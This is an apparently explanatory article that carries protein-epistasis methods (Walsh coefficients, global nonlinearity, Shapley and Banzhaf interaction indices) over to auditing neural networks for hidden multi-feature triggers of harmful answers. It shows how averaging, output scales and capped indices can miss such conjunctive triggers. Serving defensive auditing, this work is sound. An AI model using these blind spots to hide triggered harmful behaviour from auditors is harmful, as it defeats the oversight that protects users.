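An auditor also can't assume that the figure of 0.96 applies to networks. Park and colleagues note that their datasets held most of each protein constant and measured one function at a time, and they suggest that molecules with several working shapes might show more high-order epistasis. Some RNA molecules do show more. In the ribozyme with 16 varied sites, single effects and pairs explained only 54% of the variance. In *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites* (2026), Martí-Gómez and McCandlish studied an intron,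 a stretch of RNA that cuts itself out of a longer molecule and has to form one helix, then break it to form another. They reconstructed the fitness of all 65,536 variants of eight positions and attributed 42.3% of the variance to single effects, 22.2% to pairs and 35.4% to higher orders. Their model doesn't correct for global nonlinearity, so part of the 35.4% may come from the measuring scale. Even so, high-order epistasis varies enough among biological molecules that an auditor has to measure the network in question.

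### One conjunction in three backgrounds

A conjunction is the clearest example of how the choice of background affects the interactions we measure. If x_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, then a conjunction of k features that raises the output from 0 to 1 is the product x_1·x_2·…·x_k. When the background is the prompt with all k features absent, this product is a single interaction of order k and size 1.

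Now start from the prompt with all the features present and count removals. Let r_i = 1 when feature i has been removed, so that x_i = 1 − r_i. For three features the output becomes

(1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3) = 1 − r_1 − r_2 − r_3 + r_1r_2 + r_1r_3 + r_2r_3 − r_1r_2r_3

This has eight terms, all of size 1. With k features there are 2^k terms, including the constant.

To average over all backgrounds, we substitute x_i = (1 − σ_i)/2, where σ_i is −1 when the feature is present and +1 when it is absent. Multiplying out gives 2^k Walsh coefficients, each of size 2^(−k). One is the mean, and the other 2^k − 1 contribute equally to the variance, so the k-way term accounts for 1/(2^k − 1) of it.

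| Background | Nonzero terms | Size of each | Terms when k = 3 | Terms when k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All features present | 2^k | 1 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Average over all | 2^k | 2^(−k) | 8 | 1,024 |

The k-way term holds a third of the variance for two features and 14% for three.

Using the full prompt as the background gives the longest list of large terms, but it also makes the conjunction easiest to find. Removing any one of the ten features takes the output from 1 to 0, so 11 runs (the full prompt and ten single deletions) identify all ten members. The 1,013 higher-order terms arise only because removing more features has no further effect. Starting from the empty prompt, the output doesn't change until all ten features are present.

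The situation reverses when any one of the features is enough to cause the behaviour. Each feature then shows its effect when added to the empty prompt, but deleting one from the full prompt changes nothing because the others still cause the behaviour. The stale address in the email example was hidden in a similar way, since the directory lookup protected the agent from it. It therefore makes sense to test single changes from both the empty and the full prompt, which takes 2k + 2 runs for k features, or 22 for ten. These tests still miss a trigger that needs, say, five features present and five others absent.

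### A good fit that misses the trigger

In a hypothetical prompt, each of ten features adds 1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and the conjunction of all ten adds another 5. With none of the features present, the log-odds are −12. With all ten, they are −12 + 10 + 5 = 3, which is a 95% chance of a harmful answer. With any nine, they are −12 + 9 = −3, a chance of about 5%.

The best model with only single effects and pairs explains 99.1% of the variance across the 1,024 combinations. But it lacks the 968 terms of third and higher order, so its prediction for the full prompt is too low by 968 × 5/1,024 = 4.73. It predicts log-odds of −1.73, or a 15% chance of harm instead of 95%.

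Dupic and colleagues are therefore right that a large high-order interaction may explain very little variance. This holds even without mixing the two forms. The true reference-based single effects, measured from the empty prompt, exactly predict 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations and explain 99% of the variance, so the ten-way term also adds about 1% here.

The outlier count used by Park and colleagues would detect this trigger. The log-odds range over 15 units, so their threshold of 20% of the range is an error of 3 units, and only the full prompt exceeds it. That is one combination in 1,024, or 0.1%, which is within the 0.02% to 2% they found in 14 protein datasets. An auditor should read such outliers first, and should report a fitted model's largest errors alongside its variance explained. This check only works for combinations the auditor has run.

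### Many sets of coefficients fit the same network

We have discussed three backgrounds so far, but an auditor can choose from infinitely many. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for changes to a model's coefficients that don't change any of its predictions.

The simplest case is a model with a constant and one feature, which has one coefficient for "present" and one for "absent". Adding 1 to the constant and subtracting 1 from both coefficients changes no prediction. A model of three two-state features with a coefficient for every state and combination of states has 27 coefficients but only eight outputs, so no amount of data can determine all 27. A researcher has to add a rule that picks one set of coefficients, and the meaning of each coefficient depends on that rule.

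Posfai and colleagues describe a family of rules that is useful here. The researcher chooses a probability distribution for the state of each site, independently of the other sites. A single effect is the average effect of setting one site to a given state when the others follow their chosen distributions, and interactions are defined in the same way. Putting all the probability on one sequence gives the reference-based coefficients, while making all sequences equally likely gives the averaged ones. The researcher can also choose distributions between these two extremes.

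They applied this to a pairwise model of GB1, whose output is the base-2 logarithm of binding relative to the original protein. The average over all 160,000 sequences is −4.68, while the model gives the original protein −0.21, a difference of 4.47, or about 22-fold. Measured from the average sequence, single effects contribute 2.32 of this difference and pairs contribute 2.15, so interactions account for almost half of the original protein's advantage. With the original protein as the background, the same sequence has no interactions, because every coefficient describes a change away from it.

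They then averaged over three smaller regions of well-functioning sequences. On average, changing position 54 to the amino acid glycine had little effect in the region where position 41 is also glycine, but it was harmful in a region where position 41 is cysteine or alanine and position 54 is alanine. When they dropped the pairwise effects and kept only the single effects, the model built for each region predicted that region's sequences best.

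An auditor can use the same idea to stay close to prompts that people send. When all combinations get equal weight, a typical masked prompt is missing half its features. If the auditor instead keeps each feature with 90% probability, a typical version of a 20-feature prompt is missing two. The average then describes prompts near the full one, but it rarely includes cases where several features are missing together.

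Some auditors make this choice without noticing. Researchers with limited data often penalise large coefficients when they fit a regression. Posfai and colleagues show that a penalty on squared coefficients selects one set of coefficients from the many that fit. Dupic and colleagues point out that with a penalty the two forms can make different predictions, and that which one is better depends on which has the smaller or sparser true coefficients. An auditor who reports a penalised regression therefore needs to say how they coded the features and drew the masked prompts.

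### Testing whether an interaction depends on its background

An auditor can measure how much the background matters instead of arguing about which one is right. Martí-Gómez and McCandlish derive an exact relation between how much an interaction varies across backgrounds and the strength of the higher-order interactions that contain it.

Call the alternating sum for a set S in one background its local interaction. To see what it contains, write the output as a sum of Walsh terms. Switching a feature on changes its σ from +1 to −1, so taking the difference multiplies every term containing that feature by −2 and cancels every term without it. Doing this for all k features in S leaves only the terms whose sets contain S:

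local interaction of S = (−2)^k · sum, over every set U containing S, of w(U) · (the product of σ_j for the features j in U but not in S)

The term for S itself is the same in all backgrounds and gives the mean. Each of the others is positive in half of the backgrounds and negative in the other half. These terms are uncorrelated across backgrounds, so their squares add up:

variance of the local interaction = 4^k · sum, over every set U that contains S and is larger than S, of w(U)²

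Martí-Gómez and McCandlish give a version for sites with more than two states. It uses a different constant, and the variance is an average over the possible pairs of states.

The formula is easy to check for the PSD95 pair T-2F and H372A. The pair's two local interactions, −3.76 and −2.09, each lie 0.835 from their mean, so their variance is 0.835² = 0.70. The only larger set containing the pair is all three mutations, and its Walsh coefficient has magnitude 0.209. The formula therefore also gives 4² × 0.209² = 0.70.

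The same calculation works for single effects. The four effects of T-2F listed earlier, one for each background, have a variance of 2.87. The Walsh coefficients of the three larger sets containing T-2F have sizes of 0.375, 0.730 and 0.208, and four times the sum of their squares is also 2.87. Their standard deviation across backgrounds, 1.69, is about four times the size of the average effect.

In the intron, Martí-Gómez and McCandlish found that the interactions between essentially all pairs of positions varied substantially with the background. For example, the same two mutations at positions 3 and 20 interact strongly and negatively when positions 2 and 21 hold C and G, but strongly and positively when they hold U and A. Formally this is a fourth-order interaction, but it is easier to understand as a pairwise interaction whose sign depends on two other positions. An auditor could look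 for similar sign changes in a network, for example where an instruction reverses how two pieces of evidence combine.

### Running the test on a network

The relation is exact for a complete table, but an auditor can also estimate a variance from a random sample of backgrounds, and so learn something about all the larger sets containing a pair without listing them. With 100 features, each pair belongs to 2^98 − 1 larger sets.

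The auditor first chooses the pair, then randomly sets each of the other features to present or absent with equal probability. Four runs give the local interaction in that background. After repeating this for many backgrounds, the auditor calculates the sample variance of the local interactions and subtracts the part due to noise. If the runs have independent errors with variance s², noise adds 2^k · s² to the variance of a k-way local interaction, or 4s² for a pair. Dividing what remains by 4^k gives the sum of the squared higher-order Walsh coefficients.

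Suppose the output is the rate of harmful answers, again with 100 samples per combination and true rates near 50%. The standard error of 5 percentage points makes s² equal to 0.0025, so noise contributes 0.01 to the variance. If the variance measured across 200 backgrounds is 0.013, the remainder is 0.003, so the true interaction varies across backgrounds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the local interactions are roughly normally distributed, the measured variance has a standard error of about 0.0013, so the remainder is only a little over two standard errors from zero.

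An auditor who does not trust the estimate of s² can split the samples into two independent halves, calculate each local interaction once from each half, and take the covariance of the two values across backgrounds. Independent noise adds nothing to this covariance on average. Neither correction removes a grader's consistent errors, which appear in both halves.

Rare triggers are a more serious difficulty. Suppose ten features have an effect of size 1 only when all ten are present. The local interaction between any two of them is 1 when the other eight are present and 0 otherwise, so it appears in one background out of 256. Its true variance across backgrounds is 0.0039, but a sample of 100 backgrounds has a 68% chance of missing the interaction and giving an estimate of exactly zero. The auditor would need 766 backgrounds, or 3,064 runs, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With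 only ten features, testing all 1,024 combinations would take fewer runs.

The interaction is much easier to detect if backgrounds are closer to the full prompt. If the auditor keeps each of the other eight features with 90% probability, all eight are present in 43% of backgrounds, and six backgrounds (24 runs) give a better than 95% chance of seeing the interaction. With this sampling, the variance no longer equals 4^k times the sum of squared Walsh coefficients, because that formula weights all backgrounds equally. The variance still measures how much the interaction changes among the sampled prompts. But high keep rates make it harder to find triggers that require some features to be absent, so a sensible auditor would draw some backgrounds at 90%, some at 50% and some at 10%, and report the results for each rate separately.

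### Matching the background to the claim

For a presence claim, the right background is the prompt that produced the behaviour. Averaging over masked versions of that prompt would mix the interaction that occurred with interactions in prompts that nobody sent. To claim that the interaction also drives the behaviour in other conversations, the auditor should repeat the test in a sample of them and report the spread as well as the mean.

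An auditor should state the distribution of backgrounds used for an inventory, because the list of main interactions depends on it. Equal weights, which give Walsh coefficients, are suitable for predicting the network's output over all masked versions of a prompt, while high keep rates are better for explaining what the network does with ordinary inputs. The variance test can show where the inventory is incomplete. If a listed pair's interaction varies widely across backgrounds, the pair must belong to larger interacting sets. If the list contains none of those sets, the auditor should extend it or say that the pair's value depends on context. The background also includes whatever the auditor puts in place of a removed feature.

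Averages are least suitable for showing that an interaction is absent. An interaction of +3 in half the backgrounds and −3 in the rest averages to zero. An auditor looking for danger should calculate the local interaction in each of many backgrounds, including the full prompt, and report the largest harmful one. A hundred random backgrounds would be too few, since they would miss the ten-feature trigger about two times out of three even if the auditor already suspected the right pair.

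## Choosing the output scale

Even with the features and the background fixed, an auditor can get different interactions from the same model runs by recording a different output. A logit, a probability and a grade from 1 to 5 can all describe the same behaviour, and features whose effects add on one of these scales usually interact on the others.

### Three features that do not interact

Suppose a harmful answer has a logit of −5 (here, its log-odds against all other answers) when the prompt contains none of three features, and each feature adds 2 to the logit regardless of what else is in the prompt. The last two rows of the table show the alternating sums, with the featureless prompt as the baseline.

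| Features present | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 |
| any one | −3 | 0.047 | −3.05 |
| any two | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| all three | 1 | 0.731 | −0.31 |
| *Interaction of each pair* | 0 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| *Interaction of all three* | 0 | 0.06 | −0.51 |

On the probability scale, each pair of features has an interaction of 0.269 − 2 × 0.047 + 0.007 = 0.18, more than four times the effect of one feature alone. The interaction is negative on the log-probability scale, because a log-probability flattens out as it approaches zero. An auditor could therefore use the same eight runs to report that the features are independent, reinforce each other or partly duplicate each other, depending on the scale.

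The interaction in probability also depends on the starting logit. If the logit starts at −1 instead of −5, each pair's interaction is −0.24, because the sigmoid (the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities) flattens there instead of steepening.

Geneticists call this effect global nonlinearity, or global epistasis. A single curve converts an additive score into the measured output, which makes every feature appear to interact with every other. They contrast it with specific interactions, which belong to particular sets of mutations. The auditor in this example can undo the curve exactly by converting probabilities back to log-odds, but geneticists rarely know their curve in advance and have to estimate it.

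### Predicting on one scale and subtracting on another

Some formulas mix two scales. Suppose three distracting passages each lower an agent's success rate. As a fraction of the rate on a clean prompt, it is 0.8 with any one passage, 0.4 with any two and 0.1 with all three. If the passages acted independently on a multiplicative scale, a pair would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) compare two ways of measuring the gap. The multiplicative formula takes a ratio, 0.4/0.64 = 0.625. The formula they call chimeric takes a difference, 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24. By either measure, the passages do more damage together than expected. They prove that the two formulas always agree on the sign of the interaction for pairs.

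With three features the signs can differ. The multiplicative formula gives

f(123) · f(1) · f(2) · f(3) / [f(12) · f(13) · f(23)] = 0.1 × 0.8³ / 0.4³ = 0.8

This is below 1, so the three passages together are worse than the single and pairwise effects predict. The chimeric formula adds up the product of the three single values and, for each pair, its chimeric interaction times the remaining single value. It then subtracts that total from the measured value:

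0.1 − [0.8³ + 3 × (−0.24) × 0.8] = 0.1 − (−0.064) = 0.164

The result is positive, but only because the formula predicted a success rate below zero. Any measured rate would have looked better than expected.

When Chitra and colleagues drew the values at random, the two formulas disagreed on the sign of about 28% of three-way, 43% of four-way and 48% of five-way interactions, approaching the 50% expected by chance. They disagreed less often in real data. Among 7,957 three-gene interactions in yeast, switching formulas changed the category (positive, negative or ambiguous) of about 12%. Only 10 interactions changed from positive to negative, while the largest group, 466, changed from ambiguous to negative. An auditor who expects effects to multiply can avoid the problem by taking logarithms before subtracting.

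### Fitting the curve first

Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, estimate the curve from the data. They average each mutation's effect over all backgrounds, add these averages to predict each genotype's phenotype, and plot the measured values against the predictions. Global nonlinearity makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it. Sailer and Harms fit a power curve to the points and use it to straighten the measurements before calculating Walsh coefficients.

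In a simulation that contained both a curve and real interactions, the estimated coefficients matched the true ones with an R² of 0.93 with the correction for the curve and 0.24 without it. Another simulation passed five purely additive mutations through a gentle saturating curve, and an uncorrected analysis found interactions up to fourth order.

They applied the method to seven datasets in which other researchers had already reported high-order epistasis.

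| What varied | Output | Sites | Scale found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations across the *E. coli* genome | Fitness | 5 | About linear |
| Chromosomes of the fungus *Aspergillus niger* | Fitness | 5 | Saturating |
| A second set of *A. niger* chromosomes | Fitness | 5 | Saturating |
| Mutations in the enzyme β-lactamase | Bacterial fitness | 5 | Accelerating |
| A DNA-binding protein and its DNA target | Binding energy | 5 | Accelerating |
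| Yeast genes, one copy of each | Growth rate | 6 | Saturating |
| Yeast genes, two copies of each | Growth rate | 6 | About linear |

High-order epistasis remained in all seven datasets after the correction. Interactions of third order and above accounted for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, with a mean of 12.7%, and each dataset had at least one statistically significant term of fourth order or higher.

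The correction still changed many individual terms. In the β-lactamase data, two large pairwise interactions fell to almost zero, and about a fifth of the interaction terms changed sign. The original researchers had introduced the curve in these data themselves when they ranked the variants by antibiotic resistance and assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. Sailer and Harms recovered that distribution. An auditor who invents a scoring rubric for a model's answers can create interactions in the same way.

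The correction changed high-order terms the most. In the DNA-binding data, second-order terms were nearly the same with and without it (R² of 0.95), but for third-order terms the R² was only 0.43. An auditor looking for high-order interactions therefore has more reason to worry about scale than one who measures only pairs.

The 12.7% is probably not typical. Sailer and Harms point out that researchers measured and published these datasets because they were interesting. A power curve also cannot level off at both ends, so the effects of a floor or ceiling in the measurements may have remained after the correction and been counted as interactions.

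### A sigmoid for 20 protein datasets

Park and colleagues, who found that single effects and pairs explain almost everything in 20 protein datasets, used a curve that does level off at both ends:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the sum of the effects of a protein's amino acids and their interactions, and L and U are the lowest and highest values the output can take. They fitted L, U and the effects together, so they did not have to estimate the single effects on the wrong scale first.

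| Terms in the model | Median variance explained without the sigmoid | With the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Adding pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Adding triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

(The article gives both 0.92 and the 0.91 quoted earlier for the same result.) Adding triples raises the median by 0.08 without the sigmoid, which would have looked like substantial third-order epistasis, but by only 0.02 with it. The sigmoid helped most in the datasets with the most genotypes at a limit of the measurement range, which is good evidence that these limits cause much of the curvature.

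Dupic and colleagues object that several of the datasets report binding energies, which they expect to be additive without any transformation. Park and colleagues reply that researchers infer these energies from fluorescence rather than measuring them directly. Fluorescence has a floor and a ceiling, and in seven of the nine binding-energy datasets many variants lay outside the measurable range.

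The two groups also disagree about whether there is a ceiling in the dataset that measures how strongly variants of the antibody CR9114 bind an H1 influenza protein. More than 30% of the variants cluster around 9.5 on a logarithmic scale of binding strength, and none reaches 10. Dupic and colleagues note that the same technique gave values above 10 for another antibody, so it can measure higher values. Park and colleagues answer that the ceiling can differ between antibodies, and that a ceiling would produce a cluster with nothing above it. Park and colleagues' explanation seems more likely, but Dupic and colleagues also found that in several cases the clusters at high or low affinity consisted of variants with particular mutations, which a ceiling alone would not explain.

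### Interactions that look like a curve

Correcting for a global curve can also remove real interactions. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein with 12 sites, small single effects, and only four pairwise interactions, each of size −1. The simulation had no global curve, but when they fitted only single effects and plotted the simulated values against the predictions, the points followed a clear bend.

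The interactions are between sites i and j, j and k, i and k, and k and l. If we ignore the small effects of single mutations, the output is 0 with none of the four mutations and −4 with all of them, while the best additive model predicts +1 and −3. The measured values therefore fall below the prediction at both ends and, on average, above it in the middle. Someone who saw only the plot might reasonably conclude that the output had a ceiling.

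Park and colleagues repeated the simulation and found that, with single effects alone, the sigmoid slightly overstated how much variance those effects explained. Once they added pairwise terms, the model recovered the same interactions with or without the sigmoid. They call the simulated conditions unrealistic because the interactions were about six times as large as the single effects. When they cut the interactions to a third of their original size, the overstatement disappeared.

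This is a good defence of their protein results, but it only works if the model includes terms of the right order. An auditor who fits single effects, pairs and triples has no term for a ten-way conjunction, so the curve can absorb its effect.

Park and colleagues also argue that interactions can rarely produce the same pattern as a floor on the output. Features that lower the output would have to interact positively, by just enough to cancel each other's further effects, which they consider very unlikely in proteins. But every conjunction produces this pattern when measured from the full prompt, because once one of its features is removed, removing a second has no further effect.

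### When almost every output is at the floor

*Binding affinity landscapes constrain the evolution of broadly neutralizing anti-influenza antibodies* (Phillips, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) reports the CR9114 measurements, which cover all 65,536 combinations of 16 mutations. In CR9114-B, the dataset for binding to an influenza B protein, 99.9% of the variants are at the lower limit of detection. Adding a sigmoid raises the variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. Park and colleagues explained 90% of the variance with only ten single effects, but they needed about 16,000 randomly chosen genotypes to identify them, because a genotype at the detection limit provides so little information.

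Dupic and colleagues take the large number of variants at the floor as a sign of strong high-order epistasis. Binding a new target may require several contacts at once, so mutations that do nothing alone could produce binding together. In their view, the sigmoid model infers strong single effects that don't exist and predicts binding too weak to be physically meaningful, but this goes unnoticed because the sigmoid maps those predictions to the floor. Park and colleagues respond that having many variants at the floor shows only that the measuring range is limited, since the same pattern would appear if many amino acids independently weakened binding.

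Goodness of fit alone cannot determine which output scale to use. If a network produces a harmful output only when ten features are all present, then 1,023 of the 1,024 feature combinations (99.9%) never produce it, and single-feature effects explain 10/1,023 of the variance, or about 1%. An alternative model gives each feature a weight of 10, starts the score at −95, and passes the total through a sigmoid. With nine features present, the score is −5, which gives a probability of 0.7%. With all ten, the score is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. This model explains 99.95% of the variance without any interaction terms.

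These figures are very close to those for CR9114-B. A conjunction of ten of the antibody's 16 mutations would also leave 0.1% of the variants (64) above the floor. A jump from 1% to 97% is therefore no evidence against such a conjunction in the antibody data, though the similarity doesn't prove that there is one.

Park and colleagues' description of a third CR9114 dataset, for an H3 influenza protein, contains the same ambiguity. They find virtually no specific epistasis in it, yet they write that a variant must have all three of the most favourable amino acids to bind measurably. By their estimates, a variant with all three and otherwise average effects would spend 36% of its time in the bound state. Swapping any one of the three for its alternative would reduce that to below 1%. A safety auditor who found three features behaving this way would need to report that they are dangerous only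 together, even if the fitted model contained no interactions.

### Looking below the floor

Auditors have an advantage here, because they can often read logits that are far too low to affect sampled text. Suppose that in network A, each of three features adds 11 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, which start at −31. In network B, the log-odds stay at −9 until all three features are present, then jump to 2. Both networks produce the harmful answer 88% of the time with all three features and at most about 0.01% of the time with fewer. If an auditor sampled 100 answers for each combination of features, the two networks would almost certainly look alike.

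On the logit scale, network A has no interaction and network B has a three-way interaction of 11. This difference matters to an auditor searching for triggers, because single-feature tests on logits would reveal all three features in network A and none in network B. It matters much less to a user, who faces the same danger from either network. Logits are therefore better for finding triggers, and probabilities are better for stating how much harm they do.

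*Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025) avoids choosing a curve by comparing ranks. A rising curve never changes the order of the scores it acts on, so if mutations only add to one underlying score, they must rank in the same order in every background. For each pair of mutations, the method measures how far each one's rank shifts when the other is already present, adds the two shifts, and compares the total with what measurement noise would produce. In three protein experiments, it found amino acids known to touch each other about as accurately as more complicated methods did.

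If logits are noise-free, a single reversal, where the same change raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, shows that the output is not an increasing function of an additive score. The peptide mutation T-2F in the PSD95 data is a reversal because it weakens binding to the original protein and strengthens binding to the H372A protein. The test is unreliable at the measurement floor, where Carlson and colleagues note that ranks become close to random.

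A conjunction can also pass the test. In the earlier example, each of ten features added 1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and the full set added another 5. The output depends only on how many features are present and rises with each one, so no ranking changes. A curve with a sharp enough kink at the end would fit the data perfectly without any interaction. Sailer and Harms warn about this kind of overfitting and recommend the simplest curve that describes the data.

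The rank test also assumes a single underlying score. *Determinants of metal import and specificity in a bacterial transporter* reports more complex epistasis in a protein that imports manganese than earlier work had found for protein folding. It attributes the difference to the many biochemical quantities that transport depends on. A harmfulness grade may also violate this assumption if it reflects both whether the model complied and whether its answer would work.

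### Four checks before correcting

Dupic and colleagues recommend four checks before anyone applies a nonlinear transformation. All four carry over to networks, with some changes.

An auditor should not expect feature effects to add up on the probability scale, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Dupic and colleagues prefer a measured curve to a fitted one, and here the auditor already knows the curve that relates probabilities to log-odds, so converting to log-odds is the natural choice. Log-odds are also safer than raw logits, because adding the same amount to every token's raw logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Additivity is still only a starting assumption for log-odds, as a network's layers can combine features in many ways. There is even less reason to expect it for graded scores, because the step from 1 to 2 may mean something different from the step from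 4 to 5. An auditor can instead choose a grade that counts as harmful and report the share of answers that reach it.

**Are the outputs within the measurable range?** Logits usually stay within it. For sampled probabilities and grades, the auditor should report how many feature combinations have the lowest or highest possible value. Zero harmful answers in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the log-odds of the observed rate is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both harmful and harmless answers. With zero harmful answers, this gives log-odds of −5.3 for 100 samples but −7.6 for 1,000, so any interaction calculated from these values depends on how many samples the auditor took.

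For data with a clear floor, Dupic and colleagues suggest censored regression, which treats a value at the floor as "this low or lower" and leaves higher values undistorted. This is better than an arbitrary curve, but a censored model with only single effects can still fit a conjunction by giving every incomplete combination a score below the floor.

**Does a particular interaction cause the bend?** Dupic and colleagues plotted measured values against additive predictions and marked the variants carrying specific mutations. An auditor can make the same plot for any of the three outputs. When nearly all outputs are at the floor, a more useful test is to take the few combinations above it, list the features they share, and remove those features one at a time. If removing any one of them returns the output to the floor, the features form a conjunction in that background, and the auditor should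 report it even if a curve fits well. On logits, the auditor should also look for effects that change sign.

An auditor can judge a correction to the output scale by whether it gives a more concise model. Dupic and colleagues tried a logistic transformation on their antibody data, but it changed the order of the best model by one at most, so they kept the untransformed values. For a network, the auditor can compare how many terms the model needs, with and without the correction, to predict feature combinations left out of the fit. That count depends on the scale and on the background, meaning the input from which effects are measured. For the ten-feature conjunction, ten weights and a sigmoid replace 1,024 Walsh coefficients. But when effects are measured from the empty prompt, the same conjunction is a single term, which is shorter than the sigmoid model.

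## Choosing an interaction index for a neural network

Papers on neural networks use at least five formulas for the interaction among a set of features. The formulas can give different sizes and even opposite signs for the same interaction, computed from the same model runs. They all start from the same alternating sum but average it differently over the states of the other features, so choosing an index also means choosing the background against which the interaction is measured.

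### Five averages of one quantity

As before, f(T) is the output when only the features in T are on. The local interaction of a set S in a background T, where T contains none of the features in S, is

local(S, T) = sum, over every subset U of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |U|) · f(T ∪ U)

The Möbius coefficient, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, is local(S, ∅), where ∅ is the background with every feature outside S masked. It is the reference-based coefficient a(S), with the fully masked input as the reference instead of the original protein.

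The Banzhaf interaction index gives all 2^(n−|S|) backgrounds equal weight, so it is the background-averaged coefficient e(S), or (−2)^|S| · w(S). (The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* gives −2w(S) for sets of every size, which is correct only for single features. For a pair it gives half the right value with the wrong sign.)

The Shapley interaction index weights each background by its size t:

sum, over every T, of [t! · (n − |S| − t)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · local(S, T)

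The Shapley interaction index gives every background size the same total weight. For a pair among 20 features, the background with all 18 other features masked and the background with all 18 present each have a weight of 1/19, compared with 1/262,144 in the Banzhaf index.

The remaining two indices have a maximum order k, which the auditor chooses. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give every set smaller than k its Möbius coefficient. A set of exactly k features gets

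(k/n) · sum, over every T, of local(S, T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Larger sets get no value.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses regression to assign a value to each set of up to k features, so that sums of these values best predict the network's output across all masked inputs. The prediction must be exact for the fully masked and fully unmasked inputs. Every other input, with t of its n features unmasked, has a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, t) · t · (n − t)], so nearly empty and nearly full inputs count most. Weighting all inputs equally and dropping the exactness requirement gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, which is the ordinary least-squares fit that geneticists use.

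Tsai and colleagues also describe the indices in a way that makes them easier to compare. If the auditor keeps each feature outside S with probability p, then every index above, at least at its highest order, is an average of the local interaction over some distribution of p. The Möbius coefficient uses p = 0, and the Banzhaf index uses p = 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages uniformly over p from 0 to 1. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to low values of p, with density 2(1 − p), while Faith-Shap gives more weight to values near 1/2, with density 6p(1 − p).

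### A four-way conjunction reported as pairs

Suppose a network has four features and its output is 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise. To find the interaction of features 1 and 2, we need their local interaction in each of the four backgrounds. It is zero unless features 3 and 4 are both present, in which case it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Each index therefore equals the weight it gives to that background.

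The Banzhaf index gives a weight of 1/4 to the background in which both other features are present. The Shapley interaction index gives 1/3 to each of the three background sizes, and this is the only background of size two, so its weight is 1/3. Second-order Shapley-Taylor gives it (2/4)/C(3, 2) = 1/6. We can get the same weights by averaging p² over each index's keep rates p, because p² is the chance that both other features are present.

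| Index | Keep rate of other features | Single feature | Pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | even from 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | mostly low (pairs) | 0 | 1/6 | none |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | mostly middling (pairs) | −1/5 | 3/10 | none |
| Local interaction in the full prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

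The two capped indices have no place for a four-way term, so they spread it over the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues say openly that terms of the highest order also collect the effects of larger sets. The problem for an auditor is that the resulting list looks like a list of real pairs. A second network, in which each of the six pairs independently adds 1/6 to the output, has exactly the same second-order Shapley-Taylor values as the conjunction. The two networks behave very differently when features are missing:

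| Features present | Conjunction | Six real pairs | Predicted from Faith-Shap values |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| two | 0 | 1/6 | −0.1 |
| three | 0 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who relied on the pairwise values would conclude that removing one feature halves the effect, when it removes the effect completely. Faith-Shap comes closer but gives each single feature a value of −1/5, although no feature ever lowers the output.

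Two checks that take little compute would expose the problem. An auditor can calculate each reported pair's Möbius coefficient, which takes four runs and is zero here. The auditor can also raise the cap k, which would leave the values of real pairwise interactions unchanged. Here, the pairs' Shapley-Taylor values fall to zero at k = 3 and the four triples get 1/4 each, while at k = 4 only the four-way term remains.

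The pair values also shrink as a conjunction grows. For a conjunction of ten features, each pair gets 1/9 from the Shapley interaction index, 3/55 from Faith-Shap, 1/45 from Shapley-Taylor and 1/256 from Banzhaf. A researcher who discarded pairs below 0.05 would keep all 45 under the first two indices and none under the other two.

### What the axioms settle

Researchers usually defend an index by listing the axioms it satisfies. All the indices above satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Linearity means that the index of a sum of two outputs is the sum of their indices. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal values. The dummy axiom gives zero to any set of two or more features that contains one with no influence.

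The capped indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices violate this axiom but satisfy a recursive one, which defines the interaction of a pair as the change in the value assigned to one feature when the other is always present rather than always absent. In the four-way conjunction, the Shapley interaction index's six pairwise values alone add up to 2, twice the whole effect.

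More than one index satisfies efficiency, as *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes. Shapley-Taylor values are averages over random orders in which features join the input. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that other distributions over those orders would also give values with the right total. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add an interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure interaction among many features contributes nothing to sets below the cap. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the highest order too much and require the best fit instead.

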